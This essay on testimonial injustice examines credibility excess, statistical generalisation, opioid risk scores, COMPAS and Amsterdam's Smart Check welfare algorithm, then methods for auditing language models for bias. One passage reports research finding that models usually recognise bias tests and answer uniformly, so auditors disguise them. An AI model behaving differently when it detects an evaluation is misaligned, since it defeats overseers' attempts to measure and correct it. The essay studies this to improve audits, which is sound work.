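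Giving one speaker too much credibility can harm another who is given exactly the credibility he deserves. Suppose a tenant tells a housing officer that the heating is off, and the landlord says it is on. Each is right eight times in ten, and the officer starts from even odds. If she judges both speakers' reliability correctly, their statements cancel out and she should be 50% sure that the heating is off. If she judges the tenant's correctly but thinks the landlord is right 95% of the time, she will be only 17% sure.

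Fricker's rule does fault the officer for believing the landlord more than the evidence supports. The disagreement is about whether the officer has also wronged the tenant, and it seems that she has. Fricker herself calls Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest between his word and Mayella Ewell's, which fits badly with her own claim that people do not compete for credibility.

Emmalon Davis's *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (2016) describes an excess of credibility that harms the person who receives it. Center for the Humanities' *Emmalon Davis* summarises her example of students and academics of colour in mostly white institutions, whom others presume to be experts on everything about their race. The institutions then steer them into particular kinds of research, teaching and committee work. A Black economist who studies interest rates might spend her afternoons on panels about racism.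 Her colleagues defer to her because of her race and pay less attention to what she knows. This is a strong objection to Fricker because it concerns the same failure to respect someone as a knower that Fricker considers central to testimonial injustice.

Dyck (2025) describes a classroom in which male students receive too much credibility, and supports the argument of *Credibility Excess as an Epistemic Injustice* with a simulation. In it, people try two options, such as medical treatments, and share their results. Everyone reports a result correctly 85% of the time, but members of a dominant group overrate one another's reports. This makes the community settle on the better option less often. When it does, members of the dominant group become confident of the right answer sooner than the others, which Dyck considers an unfair advantage. But they are quicker only because they overreact to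 the evidence, while the other group weighs the same reports correctly. The loss of accuracy for everyone seems a better reason to object to the excess.

### The argument from accurate statistics

Suppose that members of one group really are right less often than other people about some subject. Believing them less may then seem to be no more than good judgement. The argument runs as follows:

1. A hearer should match her belief in a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is right.
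2. How often members of a group are right about a subject is evidence about a member whom the hearer does not know.
3. Accurate figures show that members of the speaker's group are right about this subject less often than other people.
4. The hearer has no better evidence about this speaker.
5. She should therefore believe the speaker less than she would believe someone from another group.
6. Because the evidence warrants no more belief than this, the speaker has no credibility deficit and suffers no testimonial injustice.

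Fricker cannot reject this outright, since the rule about matching belief to evidence is her own and she accepts that listeners have to use generalisations. But hearers can often get better evidence about the speaker. Suppose that witnesses with a clear view are right 95% of the time and those without one 55% of the time, whatever their group. If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of another happened to have a clear view, witnesses from the first group will be right 80% of the time and those from the second 70%. Once the hearer has asked a witness where he was standing and learned whether he had a clear view, knowing his group doesn't help her judge his accuracy.

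Jennifer Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), argues that Fricker's rule cannot exclude every kind of testimonial injustice. In the case of the witnesses, for example, a hearer who never asks about the view can match her belief perfectly to the little she knows and still have no excuse for not knowing more.

Sometimes a hearer has no time to ask questions and has to rely on what she knows about people in general. Even then, any statistics she uses must be relevant to what the speaker is claiming. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (de Bruin, 2025) discusses an example in which a white swimmer ignores a Black lifeguard's warning about sharks and dies. Statistics about race and schooling would not have helped her judge the warning, because they do not measure whether a lifeguard can recognise a shark.

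People also exaggerate accurate figures. De Bruin explains this with economists' research on the stereotype that people in Florida are old. About 17% of Floridians are 65 or over, compared with 13% of Americans, and people take a mental shortcut from that difference to the stereotype, even though most Floridians are younger. The same shortcut can turn a real difference in education into a false belief about race. In the 2020 census figures that de Bruin uses, 28% of Black Americans and 42% of non-Hispanic White Americans have a degree. Most people in both groups don't have one, but the shortcut leads people to think of Black Americans in particular as uneducated.

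De Bruin argues that someone can form this belief without hostility towards Black people, and that acting on it is then not testimonial injustice in the strict sense. The belief is still false and may do a lot of damage. Past injustice in access to education also helped to produce the figures behind it. De Bruin suspects that mental shortcuts cause more credibility deficits than hostility does, but knows of no precise estimates.

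The figures may also be wrong if they come from files in which officials disbelieved one group's truthful reports more often than others'. The argument then leads a hearer who trusts the files in good faith to a false conclusion. *Boult on normative expectations and testimonial injustice* (2025) examines Boult's view that such a hearer may still be to blame, whatever her evidence, because she expects too little of the group's members as knowers. The paper questions whether this is a specifically epistemic wrong and asks whether the view would blame victims of oppression whose own expectations are too low.

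### Deficits that make themselves true

Even accurate figures can result from past injustice. As Marge Sherwood keeps trying to persuade people that Ripley is a murderer, she becomes upset and struggles to explain herself. To Herbert Greenleaf, this seems to confirm that she is an unreliable, emotional woman. Fricker calls this self-fulfilment, and argues that Marge's later behaviour cannot justify Greenleaf's earlier judgement, because he did not have that evidence when he made it.

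De Bruin develops the idea using the work of the sociologist Robert Merton, who described how people can make a belief true by acting on it. If a false rumour spreads that a bank is running out of money, so many customers may withdraw their savings that the bank fails. Merton thought racial prejudice could work in the same way. American trade unions excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers, and some of the excluded workers then took jobs as strikebreakers.

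Critics reply that the unions might have excluded Black workers anyway, in which case the belief about strikebreaking was only an excuse. Anyone who says that disbelief made a group less reliable therefore has to show that the group would have been more reliable without it. Suppose police dismiss most complaints from one district. Residents who expect this may stop collecting evidence or giving details, which makes their later complaints harder to prove. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether complaints became more detailed after police began to take them seriously.

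De Bruin still calls such cases testimonial injustice, even though the low estimate of the speaker has become accurate. On Fricker's definition, they no longer involve a credibility deficit. So the argument from statistics may be correct that the latest judgement fits the evidence, but this does not excuse the earlier disbelief or give anyone a reason to let the pattern continue.

### Scores as markers of trustworthiness

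The same questions arise when a hearer relies on software. Pozzi argues that doctors treat opioid risk scores as markers of trustworthiness, meaning outward signs they use to decide whom to believe. Being a gentleman was such a marker in seventeenth-century England. A doctor hardly needs to judge a patient's credibility if an X-ray shows a broken bone, but chronic pain often leaves no such trace, so the doctor looks for some other sign that the patient is reliable.

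Pozzi's main objection is that the score is based on patterns among many patients, and that a doctor cannot apply those patterns to one patient without considering that patient's circumstances. By itself, this objection would rule out too much, since doctors constantly use evidence about populations to treat individuals. It is stronger when a doctor uses an estimate of overdose risk to judge honesty, or refuses to let the patient explain her records. Pozzi accepts that a doctor may distrust a patient when there is good reason to.

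Pozzi also thinks the scores make the injustice structural. A colleague can notice one doctor's prejudice and overrule it, but a patient's other doctors and pharmacists see the same score, and none of them can easily change it. Pozzi cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says exclusion becomes structural when institutions shut people out without anyone having to decide to.

None of this requires the software to disbelieve Kathryn, because the doctor does. Pozzi finds it harder to explain where identity prejudice comes in. She answers partly that people who need opioids already face the stigma of addiction, and partly that scores can build in social inequality. Her example is criminal history, which counts against minorities whom police watch more closely. But the inputs that NarxCare's maker later described concern prescriptions, doctors and pharmacies, so this example may not apply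 to its score. Inequality could still affect the score because poorly insured patients may see more doctors.

### Unjust stand-ins and secret methods

The philosopher Gordon Hull argues that some AI systems commit testimonial injustice. His examples are software that helps courts decide whom to detain before trial and software meant to read character from faces. In his view, these systems wrong people because they predict inaccurate and unjust stand-ins for what they are supposed to measure, such as arrests in place of crimes.

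Hull gives the example of a system whose developers claimed it could recognise criminals from photographs. They defended themselves by pointing out that crime is rare in China, so a person the system flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. Hull replies that this makes the injustice clearer, since almost anything the person could say for himself would be better evidence than the flag.

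Hull is right that such a prediction should count for very little. But an unjust proxy explains why a score is wrong, and does not show that anyone has refused to believe a speaker. If police search a man because of his face and never ask him anything, they have wronged him, but they have hardly refused to believe him. That description fits better when he gives an account of himself and a judge trusts the score instead.

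Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, locate the problem in secrecy and complexity. A New York parole board cited Glenn Rodriguez's COMPAS score when it refused to release him, despite his excellent record of rehabilitation. He compared his results with other prisoners' and worked out that the answer to one survey question was probably responsible. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the authorities, but the letter had no effect. Rodriguez could not prove that the answer was responsible because the company that made COMPAS treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret.

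Symons and Alvarado see two injustices here. The first is that the authorities gave the supervisor less credibility than the software. The second is what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of a wrong done to them, as when women had no term for sexual harassment. The second concept fits Rodriguez's case slightly awkwardly, because he seems to have had the concepts he needed and lacked only the formula.

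In Symons and Alvarado's other main example, a university dean uses software to decide whether to make an art historian an offer to stay. The software reports that her departure would not matter. The head of her department, who knows the field, disagrees. Scholars in the field value exhibition catalogues and pay little attention to citation counts. The dean trusts the software. Symons and Alvarado accept that this trust would wrong nobody if the software were the better judge. But the department head cannot check whether the software applies the wrong standards, because its methods are secret. They compare the software to an outside consultant with a checklist and a calculator, whose opinion the dean would have no good reason to prefer.

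The consultant example makes the dean's mistake easy to see, but it also suggests that the dean commits the wrong. The department head's low rank takes the place of race, class or gender, so calling this testimonial injustice means relaxing Fricker's condition. Not all software has to be secret, either. VeriPol's developers published a list of words with their weights, and a court could refuse to use any score whose maker would not do the same. Symons and Alvarado reply that some systems are too complex for anyone to follow even with full access, which is true of large language models but not of a short formula.

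### What a machine lacks

Someone can accept all these criticisms and still deny that a machine commits testimonial injustice. On this view, the wrong requires someone who listens to a speaker, holds a prejudice and can be blamed. Software meets none of these conditions, so the responsibility lies with the people who design and use it.

The claim that software hears no testimony is true of some systems. An opioid score uses prescription records, not patients' statements. VeriPol did process complaints, but in a police officer's words. A language model that rates a participant's report comes much closer to being a hearer, because it receives a statement and adjusts its answer according to how reliable it rates the source. Fricker counts writing as testimony, so the report need not be spoken.

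We can still doubt that processing a statement amounts to hearing it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, avoid this problem by not assuming that AI systems believe or know anything. They ask whether a system's output works as if the system had the relevant qualities, such as recognising that a user has knowledge of her own. This is enough to evaluate the system but doesn't make it responsible.

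A more serious objection is that a machine has no prejudice. Fricker traces identity prejudice to some ill feeling towards a group, and there is no good reason to attribute such a feeling to a scoring formula. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson offers a possible answer by defining bias by what it does. One man might believe that old people are bad with computers and conclude that an elderly woman will need help. Another might not hold this belief, even unconsciously, but always go straight from a person's age to the same conclusion. On Johnson's account both are biased, because both judge the woman as the stereotype would lead them to.

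A program can be biased in the same way without containing a statement of the stereotype. It may not even use age or race, only a proxy such as a postcode. This explains how GPT-5.6 Luna could treat reporters differently by race without holding a belief about them. That alone does not make the model prejudiced in Fricker's sense, which also requires resistance to evidence. Luna's trust in the reporter rose when researchers showed it which reports had been true. A fixed formula gives a postcode the same weight whatever happens, but so does a printed table, so the resistance to evidence lies with the people who could correct the formula and choose not to.

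If de Bruin is right, much human disbelief comes from mental shortcuts that need no hostility. Requiring ill feeling for testimonial injustice would therefore exclude many people who disbelieve speakers, including a doctor who disbelieves Black patients out of habit, as well as software. Dropping the requirement would bring more of these people under Fricker's term, and perhaps some software too. It is hard to define the term so that it includes the doctor but excludes the software based only on how each treats speakers.

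The doctor and the formula do differ in whether we can blame them. We can ask the doctor to examine her habits and apologise, but it would be pointless to ask this of a formula. The software still matters, because it can affect how much harm people do. Symons and Alvarado compare it to a loaded gun brought into a bar fight, which is not to blame but changes how much harm the people in the bar can do.

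People can be responsible for the harm even if no programmer was prejudiced. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, imagines an Ethiopian man named Negasi whose asylum claim is true but fails in a fully automated procedure. Developers often cannot explain why such a system disadvantages a group, and Miragoli argues that their own biases are not the only cause. Systems that learn from common patterns may handle unusual accounts badly. The developers and the government would still be responsible for deciding to use a system they did not understand on someone whose safety depended on the result.

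It therefore seems best to say that today's software can produce a credibility deficit, but that people and institutions commit the injustice. The answer might be different for software that acted for reasons of its own.

### Who owes an explanation, and whether accuracy is enough

If people are responsible, somebody has to answer to the person who was disbelieved. Crawford argues in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* that testimonial injustice is a failure to treat a speaker in a way that one could justify to her. A doctor who refuses a patient painkillers and can say only that the patient's score is too high has not given such a justification. The hospital should be able to tell the patient which records raised the score and how much weight the doctor gave the score. If the maker keeps that information secret, the hospital has chosen a product that prevents it from answering.

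An explanation is little use unless the person given it can respond. Karnatak and colleagues therefore require that users can inspect the basis of an output, question it and challenge it. Their framework mainly concerns professionals who use AI, but a patient or prisoner has at least as strong a reason to want the same abilities.

People also have to know that something has happened to them. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, point out that when software profiles people individually, they often cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. Women came up with the term "sexual harassment" after they met and found they shared the same experiences. Rodriguez could investigate his score because he lived among other people with COMPAS scores. A patient whom a pharmacist turns away usually has nobody to compare herself with, and may conclude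 that she was unlucky.

A score can be accurate and still unjust, so an agency that uses one owes people more than proof that it works. Even an accurate overdose score is a poor test of honesty. Using a score can also make its predictions come true. If a doctor refuses to treat a patient's pain because of her score, she may see several other doctors, which adds prescribers to her record, or buy drugs illegally, which raises her risk of an overdose.

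A score may even be accurate about honesty. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of ten complainants a 30% chance of lying, and three of them are lying. The model has made no error, and an investigator can reasonably use its scores to decide whose evidence to check. But if she closes all ten cases without asking any questions, she wrongs the seven who told the truth, who could have given her evidence that the model did not have.

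## How the bias can be found and corrected

Credibility deficits are hard to spot because people who disbelieve a speaker usually think they are only weighing the evidence. To look for these deficits in software, researchers mostly use identity-swap tests, in which a system judges the same evidence twice with only the speaker's identity changed. Because the evidence is the same, researchers don't need to know whether the speaker was telling the truth.

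### What identity-swap tests miss

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave medical cases to 17 language models in 24 configurations. They varied the patient's race and sex and compared each answer with the one for a White man with the same illness. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings matched to within one point out of ten. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and in a smaller study of four models the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

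These results suggest that a label or a name has little effect on pain ratings, but every version of a patient had the same notes. Real notes on Black patients contain more doubting words, and in Huang and colleagues' tests such words made models recommend less intensive care. A hospital could therefore buy a model that passes the identity-swap test but still recommends less treatment for Black patients.

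Testers also need to know how often a model changes its answer when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision involved caution about controlled drugs. If 18% of these controlled-drug decisions change when a tester swaps the patient's name, the name may have had no effect.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When the models had to rank four copies of one application, they always ranked them equally, whether the copies carried names suggesting different races or differed only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of bias 89% of the time.

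The researchers then disguised the test by using applications of varying quality, and only 2% of the models' unprompted answers identified it. They still found no significant effect of race or gender. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more. To check that their method could find bias, they added artificial bias to some of the rankings. They measured an added bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish biases of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

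The choice of cue can reverse the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label in 14.8 million requests for advice. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users under some cues and White users under others. They also measured how each cue shifted a model's answers. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users given the same type of cue, compared with 0.66 between users of the same race given different types. A company that tests only names therefore learns little about how its product treats people who write in African American English.

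### Refusals and combined groups

Auditors who leave out refusals can miss a bias, as Arnold and colleagues' urn game showed. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models questions about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to such a person. Llama 3.1 refused to answer 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

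Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. The researchers scored the answers for bias with seven automatic tools, including lists of offensive words and other language models. A polite refusal contains no insult, so most of the tools that could distinguish between answers rated it as harmless, and North Koreans then seemed to be treated better than before. One word list seemed to detect the difference, but only because it contained "can", which the software found in "I can't". In a second set of questions, an early version of the search for refusals missed 20 because they used a curly apostrophe.

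Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. Auditors should also count evasive answers, such as requests for clarification. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models produced these requests disproportionately often when a prompt stated the user's identity outright.

An audit can also miss bias against a group defined by both race and gender. Suppose a system wrongly disbelieves 30% of truthful Black women and 30% of truthful White men, but 10% of truthful Black men and 10% of truthful White women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 20% for each race and each gender, so comparing races and genders separately does not reveal the bias.

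Looking at combined groups can produce false alarms too. Suppose a system wrongly labels 10% of truthful White men, 15% of truthful White women and 20% of truthful Black men as not credible. If the effects of race and gender add up, it will mislabel 25% of truthful Black women. Many audits would report an extra bias specific to Black women because they fare worse than either race or gender alone would predict. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested this standard on 150 artificial datasets in which the effects of different identities did not interact. It wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 identity combinations in each dataset.

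Their method compares the effect of each combination of traits with the sum of the traits' separate effects. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 combinations per dataset. Applied to 13 open models that answered questions about invented Indian people, it flagged 3.0% of combinations. It initially missed an interaction between caste and class because there was too little data, but a further test that varied only caste and class found the interaction in 12 of the models. The right remedy depends on whether biases interact. In the example, removing the racial bias and the gender bias separately would remove all of the bias against Black women, but it would not if the two interacted.

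### Checking against independent evidence

Auditors can also compare a system's error rates for different groups of real people. They should measure those errors against evidence that did not come from the officials suspected of bias, such as a blood test, because the officials' own files may hide the bias. But such evidence may be missing for the people the officials doubted.

A good test result may not stay valid for long. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that outputs alone cannot show whether a provider has changed how it runs a model or quietly replaced the model. An agency that uses a model over the internet therefore needs to repeat its tests.

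### Training on patients' own reports of pain

Developers can also replace a biased label with one based on independent evidence, as when researchers predicted illness instead of the cost of care. In a study of knee pain, Pierson and colleagues (2021) used the patient's own report as the new label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* calls the study novel because the team built its model specifically to remedy a health disparity.

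Doctors grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. A doctor who sees a low grade may attribute the extra pain to stress or suspect the patient of exaggerating.

The team trained a neural network, a type of model that can learn patterns in images, on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people. They labelled each X-ray with how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They then tested the model on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other people.

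| Adjustment | Remaining racial gap in pain, on a 100-point scale | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Doctors' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Model's score | 6.1 | 43% |

The last column is the reduction in the gap divided by 10.6. The model also explained 32% of the gap between poorer and richer patients, compared with 16% for the doctors' grades. For the gap by education, the figures were 30% and 8%.

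The model detected features in the X-rays that matched patients' reports of pain but that the doctors' grades did not capture. It can therefore give a doctor a reason to take a patient's pain seriously even when the grade is low. A model trained to copy the grades would have learned to ignore the same features.

Including Black patients in the training data also helped. When the team retrained the model without them, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Models trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much on average. Ceccon and colleagues had found that the number of records on a disadvantaged group made little difference when many of the labels were wrong. More data seems to help when the labels come from a source without the doctors' bias.

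The model could affect who gets surgery. If surgeons assessed people with severe pain by the model's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. This is a simulation, and the team did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether patients would benefit.

It is also uncertain what the model learned. A second team used the same collection of X-rays in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), and its model recognised more than half of the painful knees that doctors had graded 0. But Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes later work in which Hill and two colleagues got models to "predict" from these X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The models had relied on irrelevant clues, such as differences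 in equipment between clinics.

Pierson's team looked for such shortcuts and found no evidence of them. Their model also predicted pain within each racial group, so it was not just recognising race. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) predicted pain from a separate collection of X-rays, with average errors of about 2 points out of 10 and similar results across races. They did not report how much of the racial gap their models explained, so the 43% still needs confirmation on other patients.

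Even if the score holds up, it is a poor test of any one patient's honesty. It explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. A doctor who dismissed a patient because the model gave her a low score would repeat the mistake the model was meant to correct.

### Reweighting in Amsterdam

When no better label is available, a developer can try to adjust the model. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, which was meant to choose welfare applications for investigation more fairly than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe the results, using data from the city.

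Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Its label was whether an application had deserved investigation, which the city admitted was partly a subjective judgement. These were the results of the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
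| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city decided to equalise the third row, so that the same share of each group would be wrongly investigated. This would not have equalised the risk to honest applicants. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of the applicants in each group, the false positive rate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones.

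To reduce the bias, the developers reweighted the training data, making some examples count more than others. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, this almost removed the gap in wrong flags between the two groups. But it widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked.

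The city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications from June to August 2023. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, but was not noticeably better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

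Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra investigations probably happened because the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training examples had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged more people than this, the same relative gap would be stronger evidence of bias.

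Reweighting therefore worked on the test data, but it didn't make the system fair in use. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting one group's results could leave problems for others, such as migrant women. Ending the project didn't remove the bias either, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, and its own tests had shown that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

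### Letting people see and answer a judgement

People can correct some mistakes themselves if they can see what others have written about them. In Sweden, more than 4.5 million of about 10 million people have read their medical notes online, according to Blease and colleagues. American rules allow clinicians to withhold notes if this would substantially reduce a risk of harm, but require them to justify it. An exception makes sense when a patient's abusive partner might read her file.

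Giving patients access to their medical notes improves their engagement with their care and their memory of treatment plans, but this does not show that doctors believe them more. The 13 million notes that Beach and colleagues studied run from 2016 to 2023, and the American access rule took effect in April 2021, so researchers could use them to check whether the racial gap in doubting words narrowed after that date. A narrower gap would not prove that doctors believed patients more, because the pandemic also changed medical care in those years and doctors might still have doubts that they no longer write down.

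Kathryn's dogs' prescriptions probably raised her opioid risk score, and a right to see the score and respond to it would have helped her. Such a right is less useful to people who lack the time or knowledge to use it. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

Job applicants seem to value human involvement and a right of appeal more than bias audits. In an experiment described in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people compared imaginary hiring systems. When the error rate was 10%, human involvement raised a system's attractiveness by 0.286 on the study's scale, a right of appeal by 0.150 and a bias audit by 0.066. These results don't show which measure would correct the most errors.

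### Human reviewers

Agencies often promise that a person will check the software's output. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register said an employee would check the applications that Smart Check flagged. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer knows and when she sees the score.

In experiments, people often defer to software, as participants choosing job candidates did in a study by Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants judged faces before seeing a classifier's answer and mostly kept their own answers when it disagreed. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but an agency could test whether its reviewers defer less if they record their own opinion first. Recording opinions first would not solve the problem completely, because the classifier's bias also affected participants' initial judgements in later rounds.

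Reviewers can correct more when they have evidence that the software lacks. In Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations prompted by caseworkers' suspicions found no wrongdoing, so investigators do clear people after looking into a case. But by then the applicant may have had to hand over bank statements or let officials into her home, and her payments may have been late.

### Training and warning listeners

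Warning people about their own prejudice has had limited success in experiments on belief. Lev-Ari and Keysar's warning helped only speakers with mild accents. Barlow and colleagues tested practice with an accent instead, and could not confirm that it reduces distrust.

Training might do more if it corrected particular false beliefs. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which half of a group of White medical students and junior doctors endorsed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did also rated a Black patient's pain lower. This correlation suggests which beliefs to correct, but does not show that correcting them would change the ratings.

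Feedback may work better than a warning, as it did for language models when researchers revealed the truth and scored the models' trust against it. Doctors and police officers seldom learn whether they were right to disbelieve someone. A hospital could tell its doctors by comparing their doubts with later scans and blood tests. None of these experiments followed doctors or officers back to work, so we don't know whether the effects of any such training last.

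### The costs of believing and disbelieving

Believing every claim cannot correct prejudice, because false claims also harm people. The jury that disbelieved Tom Robinson also believed Mayella Ewell's false accusation. A doctor who gives opioids to everyone who reports severe pain will sometimes give them to people who are addicted and not in pain.

How sure a listener needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, L the harm of ignoring a true claim and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does less harm on average than ignoring the claim when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

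p > C / (C + L).

Suppose leaving a family without heating is nine times as bad as sending an inspector unnecessarily. A housing officer should then send one whenever she thinks the complaint is at least 10% likely to be true. If she is 80% sure of a complaint made in an accent she trusts and 60% sure of one made in an accent she distrusts, both callers get an inspector. With the 70% threshold used earlier, only the first would. The lower threshold doesn't change her prejudice, but it reduces the damage.

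A criminal court can't use such a low threshold. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be at least 95% sure of guilt before it convicts. The court can still take a complaint seriously enough to want a thorough investigation, and the police can start one on much weaker evidence.

Investigations also burden people whose claims are true. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of everyone who applied for welfare, so caseworkers could not choose whom to suspect. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, says only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, about 97 of every 100 visits would be to people who had not committed fraud.
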